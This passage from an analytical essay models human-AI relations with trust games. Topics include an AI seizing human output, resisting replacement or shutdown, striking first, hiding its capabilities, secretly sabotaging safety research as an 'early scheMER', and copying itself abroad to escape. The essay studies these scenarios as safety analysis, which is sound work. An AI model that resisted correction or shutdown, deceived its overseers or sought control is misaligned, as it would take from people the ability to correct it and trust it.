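If people produce a surplus, the AI steals it and they get −4. If they don't, stealing is worth only 0.5 to the AI, so it chooses between ignoring people, which is worth 1, and paying them in advance, which is worth 2*d*, where *d* is its discount factor. If *d* is at least 1/2, the AI pays in advance and people get 2. Otherwise it ignores them and they get 0.5. Either way, people do better than if they had produced a surplus. In general, the AI pays in advance if *d* is at least its payoff from ignoring people divided by its payoff from trade.

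Thompson describes people's position as getting worse from case to case, but by these payoffs it improves at the last step. People facing a single encounter end up with either trade or subsistence. People under a taxing AI lose something every round, but they can now decide how much to produce.

People must also have a reason to deliver the zinc after the AI has paid. Thompson assigns them a payoff of 2 if they keep their promise and, if they break it, 2 minus the value of what the AI later takes, so they always keep it. But these payoffs leave out the work people save by not producing the zinc. If the advance is worth 5 and the work lowers their payoff by 3, keeping the promise gives them 2 and breaking it gives them 5 minus whatever the AI takes. They will keep it only if the AI can make them lose at least 3 by defaulting. An AI that could hurt defaulters that much could probably also threaten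 people into working without pay, and they would then have nothing to bargain with.

### Trading with bandits

Thompson adapts the fourth case from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen carried ivory, beeswax and rubber from villages in the interior to exporters on the coast. The caravans controlled the supply of guns and were often stronger than the villages, so they could rob them. Boycotting a caravan did not protect the villagers, because they couldn't run away from it.

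The villagers kept few goods in stock. A caravan paid in advance for tusks that hunters had not yet taken and rubber that nobody had yet collected, then waited months or even years for delivery. The villagers took payment mainly in things they soon used up, such as alcohol, cloth and tobacco, so the caravan couldn't come back and seize the payment. By the same reasoning, people might want a superintelligence to pay them in medicine or electricity instead of a bank balance that it could erase.

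A caravan that had paid in advance also had a reason to protect its debtors from other caravans. This could help people in Thompson's scenario, where many AIs have weak claims on them. Leeson points out that without competition, a caravan could have paid villagers barely more than they got from subsistence. A single superintelligence would have no competitors, so trade might leave people with a payoff much closer to 0.5 than to 2.

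Credit worked badly when the caravans wanted slaves. Travellers' reports from the first half of the century rarely mention credit, but those from the second half, after the abolition of the slave trade in Angola, often do. Villagers could leave rubber uncollected, but they couldn't make themselves or their cattle unavailable. If the people in the table had 1.5 worth of wealth that they couldn't withhold from the AI, instead of 0.5, the AI would pay in advance only if *d* was at least 0.75. If they had more than 2, it would always steal.

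Villages with much of their wealth in slaves and livestock also demanded tribute before they would trade. The demand didn't stop caravans set on robbery, but the tribute from patient caravans helped cover the losses. With 1.5 at risk and a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would pay up to 0.3 in tribute for permission to trade.

Withholding output can protect what people would make in the future, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that wants the land they live on, because land, metals and sunlight are there whether or not people work.

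### Whether people could really leave

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, full confiscation, requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish theft, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Thompson argues that full confiscation is not an equilibrium if any one of these conditions fails by enough.

People's ability to leave does not always deter a stronger AI from stealing. In Thompson's second case, an impatient AI takes everything in the first round even though people can flee, and leaving only reduces their later losses. If the AI takes their food or power supply in that first round, they may not survive long enough to leave.

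People also need somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival AI might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. But if the neighbouring AIs are copies of one model, a rival will probably be as impatient as the AI people are fleeing and rob them when they arrive.

The AIs might also agree not to accept refugees. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, since new arrivals bring zinc, but patient AIs could keep it for fear that the others would start accepting refugees too. Patience therefore makes an AI more willing to spare people but also better able to collude against them. Thompson treats collusion as a way to reach the third case, where a patient AI taxes people but doesn't rob them.

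A strong AI might stop people from leaving. Suppose competition limits it to taking 5 from people each round, but it could take 7 if they couldn't leave. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 2 a round is worth 20 in total, so the AI would give up as much as 20 to keep them from leaving. An AI has the most to gain from blocking exit when its people would benefit most from being able to leave.

Thompson also treats humanity as one player that decides whether to leave, but real miners would have to decide separately. A miner may not be able to earn a living under the rival unless the smelter and the railway move too, so everyone might wait for someone else to move first. If some people could leave easily and others couldn't, the AI could probably tell them apart, and might skim from the first group while robbing the second.

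### Whether the AI would need human output

All of this assumes that people produce something the AI wants. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. Thompson could accept this, because an AI that could mine its own zinc might still prefer to leave the mining to people.

Thompson's reason is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817. Econlib illustrates it with a master who is better than an apprentice at every task. The apprentice should still wind the bobbins, because the master's time has more valuable uses. Thompson argues that a superintelligence might likewise leave zinc to people and save its computing power for work such as interstellar engineering.

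Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big* accepts Ricardo's result on comparative advantage but denies that it protects people. In one example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes everything itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, so both save time even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

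This arithmetic holds only if Sylvania's workers go on existing. They use land and energy, and Freedonia might gain more by using those itself than by trading for Sylvania's hot dogs. Horses could still pull loads after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Yudkowsky adds that Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, which is like $77 to somebody with $170 billion. An AI that doesn't care about people would compare sparing Earth with what else it could produce from the same sunlight. People who find the small fraction reassuring are comparing it with the AI's total wealth instead.

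*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. Ricardo showed that trade leaves both sides better off than they would be alone, which assumes that each can choose to be left alone. In trust-game terms, self-sufficiency is the outside option for Ricardo's countries, and horses never had that option. A conqueror who can take the land and command the labour still has a reason to divide the work efficiently, but the conquered may gain nothing from it.

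That objection refutes the claim that people would prosper by trading freely with a superintelligence. It is weaker against Thompson's third case, where people have no choice either, because Thompson needs comparative advantage only to show that human output is worth taxing. Yudkowsky's point about land and sunlight is the more serious problem for this case, because it affects what the AI gets after taking everything.

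In the earlier example, the AI's takings fell from 10 to 4 after a full theft. Suppose it could instead fill the land with machines and get 7 a round, compared with 6 from taxing people. Taking everything would then be better for it at any discount factor. If replacing people also meant a one-off loss, the AI would still gain from doing so as long as the loss was less than 5 at a discount factor of 0.5, 13 at 0.9, or 103 at 0.99. A more patient AI therefore has more reason to spare people while nothing can replace their output, but it will accept a larger loss to get rid of them once machines can do better with the same resources.

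Suppose instead that the AI knows it will need people for only two more rounds. If it steals now, it gets 10 this round and 4 the next. If it taxes them now and steals in the last round, it gets 6 and then 10. The second plan is better when its discount factor is at least 2/3, the same threshold as before. People who didn't know its plans would see only a moderate tax until the round in which they lost everything.

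Some defenders of comparative advantage accept part of this. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who had used the principle to argue that people would keep their jobs. Smith warns that if AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. He adds that governments would probably prevent this by taxing the owners or limiting how much energy AI may use. That is reasonable while governments can enforce such limits, but it relies on the conditions of Thompson's first case, because an AI too strong to punish would not have to obey them.

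Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* guesses that the chance of this happening is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. It argues that technological progress will eventually slow and that land and energy, which investment can't expand, will then limit production. It adds that people might still live well despite low wages. They would need some other income to do so, and an AI that could take whatever it wanted could take that too.

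### An AI that ignores people

In Thompson's fourth case, the AI leaves people at subsistence if it doesn't think trade is worth waiting for. This is much better than theft only if ignoring people does them no harm. An AI that builds factories without considering people may poison their water, and one that captures all the Sun's light would kill them without taking any of their property.

Thompson acknowledges the danger and suggests, following the economist Ronald Coase, that people could pay the AI to do less damage. Greater damage would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay, but it wouldn't give them more to offer. The AI in this example is self-sufficient, so it may want nothing they can make, and it could take any resources it did want. Thompson says the bargain depends on the cost of defining and enforcing its terms. If nobody is strong enough to punish the AI, people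 have no obvious way to make it keep its side of the bargain.

Pollution that makes people less productive lowers the taxing AI's own income, so Thompson expects a patient AI to limit its pollution. People may therefore be safer with an AI that exploits them than with one that has no use for them, as long as they remain worth exploiting.

### An AI that can't trust its successors

An AI might never become strong enough to do any of this because it would face a control problem of its own. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) starts from a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take whatever they want from the weak. In that economy, an AI that is stronger than everybody else and always wants more ends up with everything. But an AI built to make paperclips starts with no power to take anything, and Gans asks how it would get that power.

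Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would therefore have to switch on an AI whose goal is power. The new AI would be stronger and would use all the resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches it on, like a first player who exits a trust game. It will still create AIs that do research, because those can't take its resources.

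The paperclip AI might try to avoid the problem by designing the new AI to hand over whatever it gained. Gans doubts this would work, because the new AI could never be certain it had enough power and so would keep accumulating more. But an AI might have better ways than people do of checking a successor. It could run many copies using few resources, and in the plain trust game, being able to simulate the other side with few resources and see its choice is enough to make cooperation possible.

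Gans accepts that the result fails if an AI can improve itself directly while keeping its goals. Thompson similarly sets the argument aside by assuming a superintelligence strong enough to control any AI it creates. Whether the result holds therefore depends on how AIs improve themselves, which economic theory can't settle.

Even if Gans is right about power, an AI that pays for everything can still make some people worse off by bidding up the price of energy. People who sell energy would gain, but those who buy it might be unable to heat their homes. Gans therefore goes too far in concluding that AIs couldn't make people worse off if they were unable to seize resources and had to get them by voluntary trade.

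The result also doesn't cover an AI built to seek power. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, which explains Gans's argument in plain language, describes this as the greater danger. Such an AI wouldn't need to create a stronger one with a different goal, and the person who switched it on would have made the mistake that the paperclip AI avoids.

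## When neither side can leave: conflict, rights and trade

Unlike a superintelligence that people can't hurt, an AI roughly as strong as humanity might need to strike people in self-defence, because they could still shut it down. People who expected an attack would have the same reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this case as a game that neither side can leave. They argue that people would be safer if such an AI could make contracts, own property and sue.

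### A standoff without an exit

The AI in their model plans strategically and has goals that only partly match people's. It also has what they call moderate power, meaning people can't reliably control it but it can't count on winning a fight. Under current law it is somebody's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would do better with one that shares 80 percent, and the courts and police would back the company if the old AI resisted replacement. The old AI would achieve almost nothing it wants if it were replaced, so it has good reason to resist.

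Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. Switching the AI off, which was the human's exit in the off-switch game, therefore counts as an attack here.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | (1000, 1000) | (5000, 0) |
| Humans ignore the AI | (0, 5000) | (3000, 3000) |

If the AI ignores people, they get 5000 by attacking it and 3000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring it. People do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1000 each, though each would get 3000 if neither attacked.

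A side that ignores the other stays within reach and can lose everything, so ignoring is not an exit. Salib and Goldstein don't include a real exit, but suppose each side could go somewhere safe and get 1500 whatever the other did. Mutual attack would no longer be an equilibrium, because either side could leave and get 1500 instead of 1000. Peaceful coexistence would not be one either, because attacking a side that ignores you would still bring 5000 instead of 3000. If whoever stayed behind got 3000, one side would leave and the other would keep the territory. An exit worth less than 1000 would change nothing. An AI might leave by copying itself to computers abroad, but humanity has no obvious place to go.

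### Protection without payment

Threatening the AI with punishment, such as a fine or a ban, doesn't help in this situation, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off if they can has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask what people could offer it instead.

One possibility is to give the AI basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted or given new goals. People could still make the AI work for them nearly all the time, so their uncooperative move is now to exploit it instead of destroying it. The AI can either attack or obey.

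| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exploit the AI | (1000, 1000) | (3500, 1500) |
| Humans ignore the AI | (0, 5000) | (3000, 3000) |

An exploited AI now gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking, so it obeys. People get 3500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. This is the only equilibrium, and both sides do better than in a war. But if people left the AI alone, it would attack them, because attacking would get it 5000 instead of 3000.

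An unopposed attack gives people 5000 and the AI 0. The protections move 1500 of that from people to the AI. The AI needs more than 1000, or it would rather fight, and people must give up less than 2000, or they would rather leave the AI alone. Salib and Goldstein point out that this range can easily disappear. If an unopposed attack is worth 3999 to people instead of 5000, they can give up less than 999, which is not enough for the AI. No set of protections then makes it an equilibrium for people to exploit and the AI to obey.

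This makes the arrangement look more fragile than it is, because Salib and Goldstein consider only equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice. If the protections give the AI 1001 and leave people 2998, there is still an equilibrium in which people exploit the AI 99.9 percent of the time and the AI attacks only about 0.2 percent of the time. The danger then grows gradually as attacks become less profitable. If an unopposed attack is worth 3500 and the AI again gets 1001 for obeying, the AI attacks about a third of the time, which is far from safe but better than certain war.

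Their other objection is harder to answer. Whatever the protections give the AI is taken from people, so people would always gain by weakening the protections later. An AI that expects this faces the same choice as in the original game, and it attacks.

### Many small trades

Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on trade that benefits both sides. For example, people could give an AI computing time to use for its own purposes in exchange for a vaccine, which the AI might be able to design. A court can enforce this agreement, since breaking it doesn't bring down the legal system. By contrast, an agreement not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

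Without a court, the swap is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform, 1 if neither does, and 5 if it takes the other's goods and gives nothing, which leaves the other with 0. Suppose a court makes a side that cheats pay what it owes, and legal costs leave both sides with 2. Each side now gets 3 if both perform and 2 if one cheats, so both perform and nobody goes to court.

Besides the right to make such bargains, the AI needs the right to own property, because otherwise its owner could take whatever it earned. It also needs the right to sue anyone who damages it, because an offer from someone who is free to destroy it is closer to a threat. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib accepts that the package of rights would have to include some protection against being turned off and the freedom to work for other people. Developers would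 no longer own such systems in the ordinary sense, and people could no longer routinely end the relationship by turning the AI off.

In return, they would get a smaller kind of exit. Either side can turn down a particular bargain, losing the payoff of 3 it would have brought, without having to defeat the other side first.

An unopposed attack gains 5,000 but ends the game. Trade gains each side only 3 per round, but it can be repeated, and after 1,667 rounds each side has gained 5,001. If both sides expect to trade for that long, neither gains by attacking a partner that wants to go on trading.

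Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. The experiment is good evidence that a financial stake can change political choices, but the voters were not deciding whether to destroy the people they traded with.

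### How long trade has to last

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that a gain in the last round matters as much as one today. With a constant discount factor *d*, a gain of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5000 only when *d* is at least 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. At *d* = 0.999, for example, endless trade is worth 3000, less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting the future would in general just mean that more rounds were needed, which is wrong for a constant discount factor.

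How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. At 0.9994, each side can discount the future by up to about 20 percent a year if a round is a day, but only about 0.7 percent a year if it is a month. That discount has to include the risk that a new government abolishes the AI's rights. A world with millions of small contracts a day might meet this requirement, while occasional large deals between an AI and a government probably wouldn't.

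Growth could help. If the gain from trade rose by 0.1 percent each round while the gain from attacking stayed at 5000, a discount factor of about 0.9984 would be enough. But as trade made both sides richer, each would have more for the other to seize, so the gain from attacking would probably rise too.

The proof in their appendix has no discounting either. It uses three rounds, in which each side gets 4 from a round of trade and a side that attacks while the other doesn't gets 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12, more than the 10 from attacking. The argument works only because an attacker's total is fixed at 10 however late it attacks, as if it had to hand back its earlier earnings. If it kept them, a side that traded twice and then attacked would have 8 + 10 = 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, by backward induction, in the first.

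With no known last round, it makes no difference whether attackers keep their earnings, because the choice in every round is between 5000 and the value of all future trade. But Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee running out of things to trade in the near future, they should expect a war then, and so fight now. An end two million years away might be too remote to affect anyone's choice. The dispute over comparative advantage is about whether people will have anything to sell to a much more capable AI, and trade has a chance as long as both sides are unsure of the answer.

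### A peace that depends on expectations

Even when trade is worth enough, war remains possible. Write *V* for the total value of continued trade to each side. The game then becomes:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | (1000, 1000) | (5000, 0) |
| Humans trade | (0, 5000) | (*V*, *V*) |

If *V* is above 5000, mutual trade is an equilibrium. So is mutual attack, because a side that is about to be attacked gets 1000 by fighting and 0 by offering to trade. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may go after a hare alone if he doubts the other. The players now have a coordination problem rather than opposed interests, because each wants to do whatever the other will do.

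A side that thinks the other will trade with probability *r* expects *rV* from trading and 5000*r* + 1000(1 − *r*) from attacking. Trading is better when *r* is above 1000/(*V* − 4000).

| Total value of trade | Constant discount factor that gives this value | How sure each side must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.9994 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 0.9995 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 17% |

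The point at which trade first beats attack is of little practical use, since a one-in-five-hundred doubt about the other side would be enough to start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to win partly because it is "risk-dominant", meaning here that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack. That requires a *V* above 6000, or more than 2,000 rounds without discounting. They also call cooperation risk-dominant in their appendix, but there it only ties with attack. If the other side is equally likely to do either, trade brings an average of (12 + 0)/2 = 6 and attack brings (10 + 2)/2 = 6.

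Salib and Goldstein see the law as a way to settle these expectations. A public rule that courts will enforce AI contracts gives judges, police officers and companies a common plan, and it gives the AI a reason to expect that they will follow it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a plan a focal point, an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Salib and Goldstein add that the law would still serve this purpose even if it could not change anyone's payoffs.

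For the same reason, they would grant rights early, before any AI is dangerous. People would then have made the first peaceful move at a time when they could have forced the AI to work for nothing. They describe this as a costly signal, one that only somebody who means it would send. But the sacrifice may be small, since they also say that people might earn more by trading with a weak AI than by coercing it. People who planned to abolish the rights once an AI became threatening could also be generous beforehand, just as a misaligned agent can handle small orders honestly. Early rights should make an AI somewhat more confident, but they are weak evidence of what people would do when frightened.

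### When one side is growing stronger

Filan's main challenge to Salib is that the balance of power will shift, because developers can improve software faster than anybody can improve people. If people expect to be at the AI's mercy in ten years, they may prefer to attack while they can still win, and an AI that foresees this may attack even sooner. Historians call this pattern the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

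Salib and Goldstein use an example, for another purpose, in which a war would destroy 20 percent of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side would get 40 percent on average from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that, such as half each.

Now suppose everyone knows that the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent. It could then get 72 percent by fighting, so people could keep at most 28 percent in peace. They can get 40 percent on average by fighting today. The AI could promise to leave them half, but it would later gain by breaking the promise, so people attack now. This can happen even if nobody is mistaken or malicious. With these numbers, people attack only if the AI's chance of winning will rise above 75 percent.

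Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. This can work if the gains are large enough. If peace increased total resources by half, to 150, a later war would be worth 108 to the AI, so people could keep up to 42, slightly more than the 40 they would get from attacking. With an increase of 40 percent, they could keep at most 39.2 and would still attack. Even with the larger increase, they would need to bargain well, because the AI might offer less than 42.

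When Filan asked how worried one should be about early strikes, Salib answered "medium worried". He and Goldstein would try to slow the shift. In return for its rights, an AI would accept duties not to buy weapons, not to seek political influence and not to improve itself without human oversight. It would also have to report what it used its computing power for. They would not give it rights to privacy, to copy itself freely or to improve itself. People could also keep the means to make a war more damaging. One of their ideas is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, which would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people.

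Fines become useful at this point, because an AI with property has something to lose other than its existence. But the duties work only while people can detect and punish violations. An AI that expected to outgrow those controls could keep filing reports and paying fines only until it did.

Disagreement about who is stronger is a separate danger. If each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent of total resources from a war, so no division can satisfy both. Salib told Filan that uncertainty about who would win doesn't cause this problem if both sides make the same estimate. Good tests of what an AI can do would help the two sides agree on the odds, though an AI may prefer to hide its strengths until it needs them.

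### Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma

All of this assumes that each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would give a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is a common model of conflict and because they consider it the hardest to escape.

The choice matters most for an AI that needs people. Suppose an AI that defeated humanity would struggle to run power stations and replace broken chips, while people who shut it down would lose systems they depended on. If an unopposed attack brought either side 2000 instead of 5000, the game would be a stag hunt from the beginning. Even if they never traded, each side would leave the other alone if it thought the other was more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

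The dependence has to be mutual. If the AI would gain only 2000 from an unopposed attack but people would still gain 5000, people would attack whatever the AI did. The AI would foresee this and attack too, and both would get 1000. The dependence also has to last. As robots learn to maintain data centres, the AI's gain from an unopposed attack rises, and once it passes 3000 the AI is again better off attacking.

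If war were so destructive that each side would rather surrender than fight, the game would be chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose each side loses 1000 if both attack, and a side that is attacked and doesn't fight back still gets 0. In one equilibrium each side attacks two thirds of the time, so there is a 44 percent chance of a war that neither wants.

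Trade helps in both games. In the stag hunt, trade with a total value of 5000 lowers the confidence each side needs from 50 to 25 percent. In chicken, if trade is worth more than 5000, it becomes the best choice whatever the other side does, which removes the coordination problem. This supports Salib and Goldstein's claim that they took on the hardest case.

But they also use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that giving an AI rights is fairly safe. Without rights, they say, war with a moderately powerful AI is practically certain, so at worst rights delay it. They accept that a delayed war could be worse, because an AI might use its wealth to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. The prisoner's dilemma is the worst case for their solution, but assuming it also makes the solution's risks look smallest. If the starting point is a stag hunt, rights could make war more likely.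 The two sides might otherwise have left each other alone, and an AI that buys chips and robots with its earnings reduces the dependence on people that made peace possible.

### Humanity and AI as single players

Salib and Goldstein treat "humans" and "AIs" as one player each. They suggest that this may be accurate for AIs, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as one, and the first very capable AI might discourage investment in others.

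Salib and Goldstein use a conflict of interest to explain why people would attack a misaligned AI by default. A company that switches off the AI gets the whole benefit of replacing it, while everyone shares the danger that it will fight back. Suppose the company gains 10 from a shutdown that has a 1 percent chance of provoking an attack, and the attack would do 5000 in harm to humanity. The expected harm is 50, which is more than the gain, but if the company bears only a hundredth of that harm, its share is 0.5 and it goes ahead. Legal rights for the AI would then work partly by stopping one group of people from starting a war that involves everyone else.

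Companies would also have to be willing to create AIs they couldn't own. Salib suggested to Filan that an AI might owe its developer perhaps 15 percent of its revenue until the investors had made a large but limited return. This would make trade slightly less attractive to the AI. If the charge reduced its gain from 3 to 2.55 a round, trade would take 1,961 rounds instead of 1,667 to beat an attack. Salib concedes that where peace is only just worthwhile, such a charge could make war the better option.

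### Why an AI would doubt a human promise

Most trust games about AI focus on whether the AI will keep its side of a bargain, but here the AI has at least as much reason to doubt that people will keep theirs. As Salib told Filan, if a company took the money in a digital wallet that one of its models used, it would be taking what the law already treats as the company's own. A statute could change that, but a later legislature could repeal it.

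Salib and Goldstein argue that people would let AI systems keep their contract rights because people profit from those rights too. Foreign companies can't vote in the United States, yet American courts enforce their contracts, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that trading is pointless. This is a good reason to expect the rights to last in ordinary times, but a weaker one in a crisis, when people may care more about the chance of losing everything than about gains from trade such as a new vaccine.

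They also assure readers that people could still override the rights. If some AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite against sharing the world with them, and overriding rights that existed only for human safety would raise fewer moral problems than overriding a person's. An AI could find this alarming or reassuring, depending on when people would withdraw the rights. If they would do so only after an attack, the threat of losing the rights gives the AI a reason to behave well. If they might also do so after an accident, or because of something another AI did, good behaviour protects it much less.

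### Deals with misaligned AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests a more limited approach that needs no new legal status for AI, in which developers could compensate a misaligned AI for helping them. The proposal concerns an AI that secretly works against its developers but is so weak that its chance of ever gaining much control of the future is about 1 percent at most. In return for compensation, such an AI might admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or report security holes that a more dangerous successor could use.

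This is the trust game with the roles reversed. The AI goes first and makes itself vulnerable, and people then decide whether to pay. With the human's payoff still written first, the game might look like this:

```
AI
 ├── refuse ───────────────────── (0, 0)
 └── help ─── Humans
                ├── pay ───────── (2, 2)
                └── don't pay ─── (5, −4)
```

The AI now faces the shop owner's original choice, so it refuses unless it thinks the chance of payment is at least two thirds. Redwood Research regards this as the main obstacle, and notes that people can partly offset the AI's doubts by offering more. If payment were worth 8 to the AI instead of 2, a one-in-three chance would be enough. But a larger payment is also more tempting to withhold, and an offer that looks too good may make the AI more suspicious.

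A weak AI may accept poor odds of payment because its alternatives are poor. If it refuses, its developers will probably replace it within months. If replacement is worth −3 to it, a one-in-six chance of payment is enough for it to accept, as it was for the shop owner who had almost nowhere else to buy her stock. The AI could instead help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, but the later AI may have quite different goals and, unlike people, doesn't yet exist to make an agreement.

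Even an AI that wants as much of the world as it can get might agree to a deal. Suppose it has a 0.5 percent chance of eventually controlling everything, and people offer it 1 percent of all resources to give up trying. It should accept if it thinks they are more than 50 percent likely to keep their promise. An AI with a 20 percent chance of taking over would want more than 20 percent of all resources even if it trusted people completely, so people can offer less if they make a deal before an AI becomes powerful.

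Redwood Research suggests making payment more believable by giving the money to a foundation whose trustees have a duty to represent the AI. Most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word. Once people have handed over the money and can't get it back, they no longer gain by refusing to pay. The AI then has to trust the trustees instead of the company, and be patient enough to value money it may not receive for years. The delay also helps people, because an AI that is owed money by a human-run foundation has a reason to want people to stay in charge.

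Negotiating is risky for the AI because it may reveal that it is misaligned, and its developers could then retrain it without compensating it. The AI will normally forget the conversation, while the developers keep the record. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to promise compensation for the admission alone, and to compensate the AI immediately for anything they can check right away. Developers can easily check a working demonstration of a security hole, but they can't easily check a promise to stop subtle sabotage, so they would also have to trust the AI.

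Developers can also damage their own credibility through ordinary research, because they sometimes train models on documents about invented events to see what the models come to believe. An AI that knows this has reason to suspect that the foundation, the trustees and the money are also invented. Paying real AIs for small, checkable favours would be some evidence that they are real, provided later AIs can tell the records of those payments from invented ones.

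## Many users, many developers

A shop owner who drops her AI purchasing agent does little harm to its developer if thousands of other shops keep theirs. The developer responds to how its customers behave as a group, and each customer's best choice depends partly on what the others do. In these larger games, users exit by not adopting a system or by dropping it. The other player is the developer rather than the AI, which is its product, and the developer can gain revenue and save money on safety.

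Researchers usually study such populations with evolutionary game theory, which doesn't assume that anyone reasons backward from the last move. People meet, earn payoffs, and occasionally compare themselves with someone else, tending to copy whoever earns more. In a common version, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−*βD*)), where *D* is how much more the other person earns and *β* is how strongly earnings affect the choice. With *β* = 0.1, an advantage of 1 gives a 52 percent chance of copying and an advantage of 10 gives 73 percent. A few people also switch at random, so a strategy that has died out can return. Researchers use these models to find which strategies, or mixtures of them, last.

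In the running example, exploitation spreads among developers while customers trust them, and exit spreads among customers once fewer than two thirds of developers are honest. Copying therefore leads to the same result as backward induction.

### Trust as checking less often

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) defines trust as checking a partner less often once it has cooperated for a while. This separates trust from cooperation, since a person can cooperate while checking everything.

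Their players meet for 50 rounds on average in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual exploitation gives 0, while a lone exploiter gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Never |
| Always exploit | Exploits | Never |
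| Tit-for-tat | Copies the partner's last move | Every round |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until cooperative moves outnumber the others by three, then simply cooperates | Every round at first, then a quarter of rounds |
| Patient exploiter | Cooperates until the partner trusts it, then exploits | Every round at first, then never |

A trusting cooperator who catches her partner exploiting her goes back to tit-for-tat for good.

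Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 a round, net of checking, while two trusting cooperators each earn about 0.93. The danger is the patient exploiter, which can exploit its partner for about four rounds before a check exposes it. By the formulas in the paper, it earns about 10 over 50 rounds, compared with 46 if it had stayed honest as a trusting cooperator. Betraying a population of trusting cooperators yields more than cooperating only if they check less often than about once every 29 rounds.

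In the simulations, trusting cooperators are the most common strategy when a check lowers the checker's payoff by up to about 0.3. When it lowers the payoff by more, most players always exploit. Adding the trusting cooperator and the patient exploiter raises cooperation in nearly every setting. The exception is when checks lower the payoff only slightly but trusting players rarely make them. Tit-for-tat would have kept everyone cooperating in that setting, but patient exploiters can spread when trusting players rarely check.

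The stakes also affect which strategies succeed. If all payoffs shrink to a tenth, checking protects too little to be worthwhile, and exploitation wins. If payoffs grow a thousandfold and relationships last only 20 rounds, patient exploiters dominate. At high stakes, trusting cooperators do well only in long relationships.

In a follow-up, *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) let players occasionally make the wrong move by accident. Between two tit-for-tat players, one slip sets off a run of retaliation. A trusting cooperator often misses the slip because she isn't checking, so cooperation continues. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust helps most when players slip in 2 or 3 percent of rounds. In a stag hunt without mistakes, it adds almost nothing, because players who always cooperate do well without paying for checks. Perret and colleagues also cite an experiment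 in which people checked less when checking cost more, and less in later rounds.

Both models are symmetric, so they don't fit a customer and an AI system well. Han and colleagues suggest that a user "defects" by refusing to use the agent and asking for a human instead. But in their payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperative partner earns 2 instead of 1, and it's hard to see why a user would gain by refusing an agent that serves her well.

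### Safe and unsafe developers

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by giving users and developers different moves. A developer supplies either a safe product or an unsafe one and keeps to that choice throughout the relationship. A user decides when to adopt the product and how often to check it. The game has no regulator as a player, but an unsafe developer incurs a fixed penalty when people use its product.

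In most of their examples, a relationship lasts ten rounds. A safe product is worth 4 a round to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The developer earns 4 whenever she uses its product, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty can be as low as 0.1. If a check costs 0.4, the average payoffs per round are as follows, with the user's first:

| User's strategy | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
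| Always adopt, never check | (4, 3.5) | (−0.8, 3.9) |
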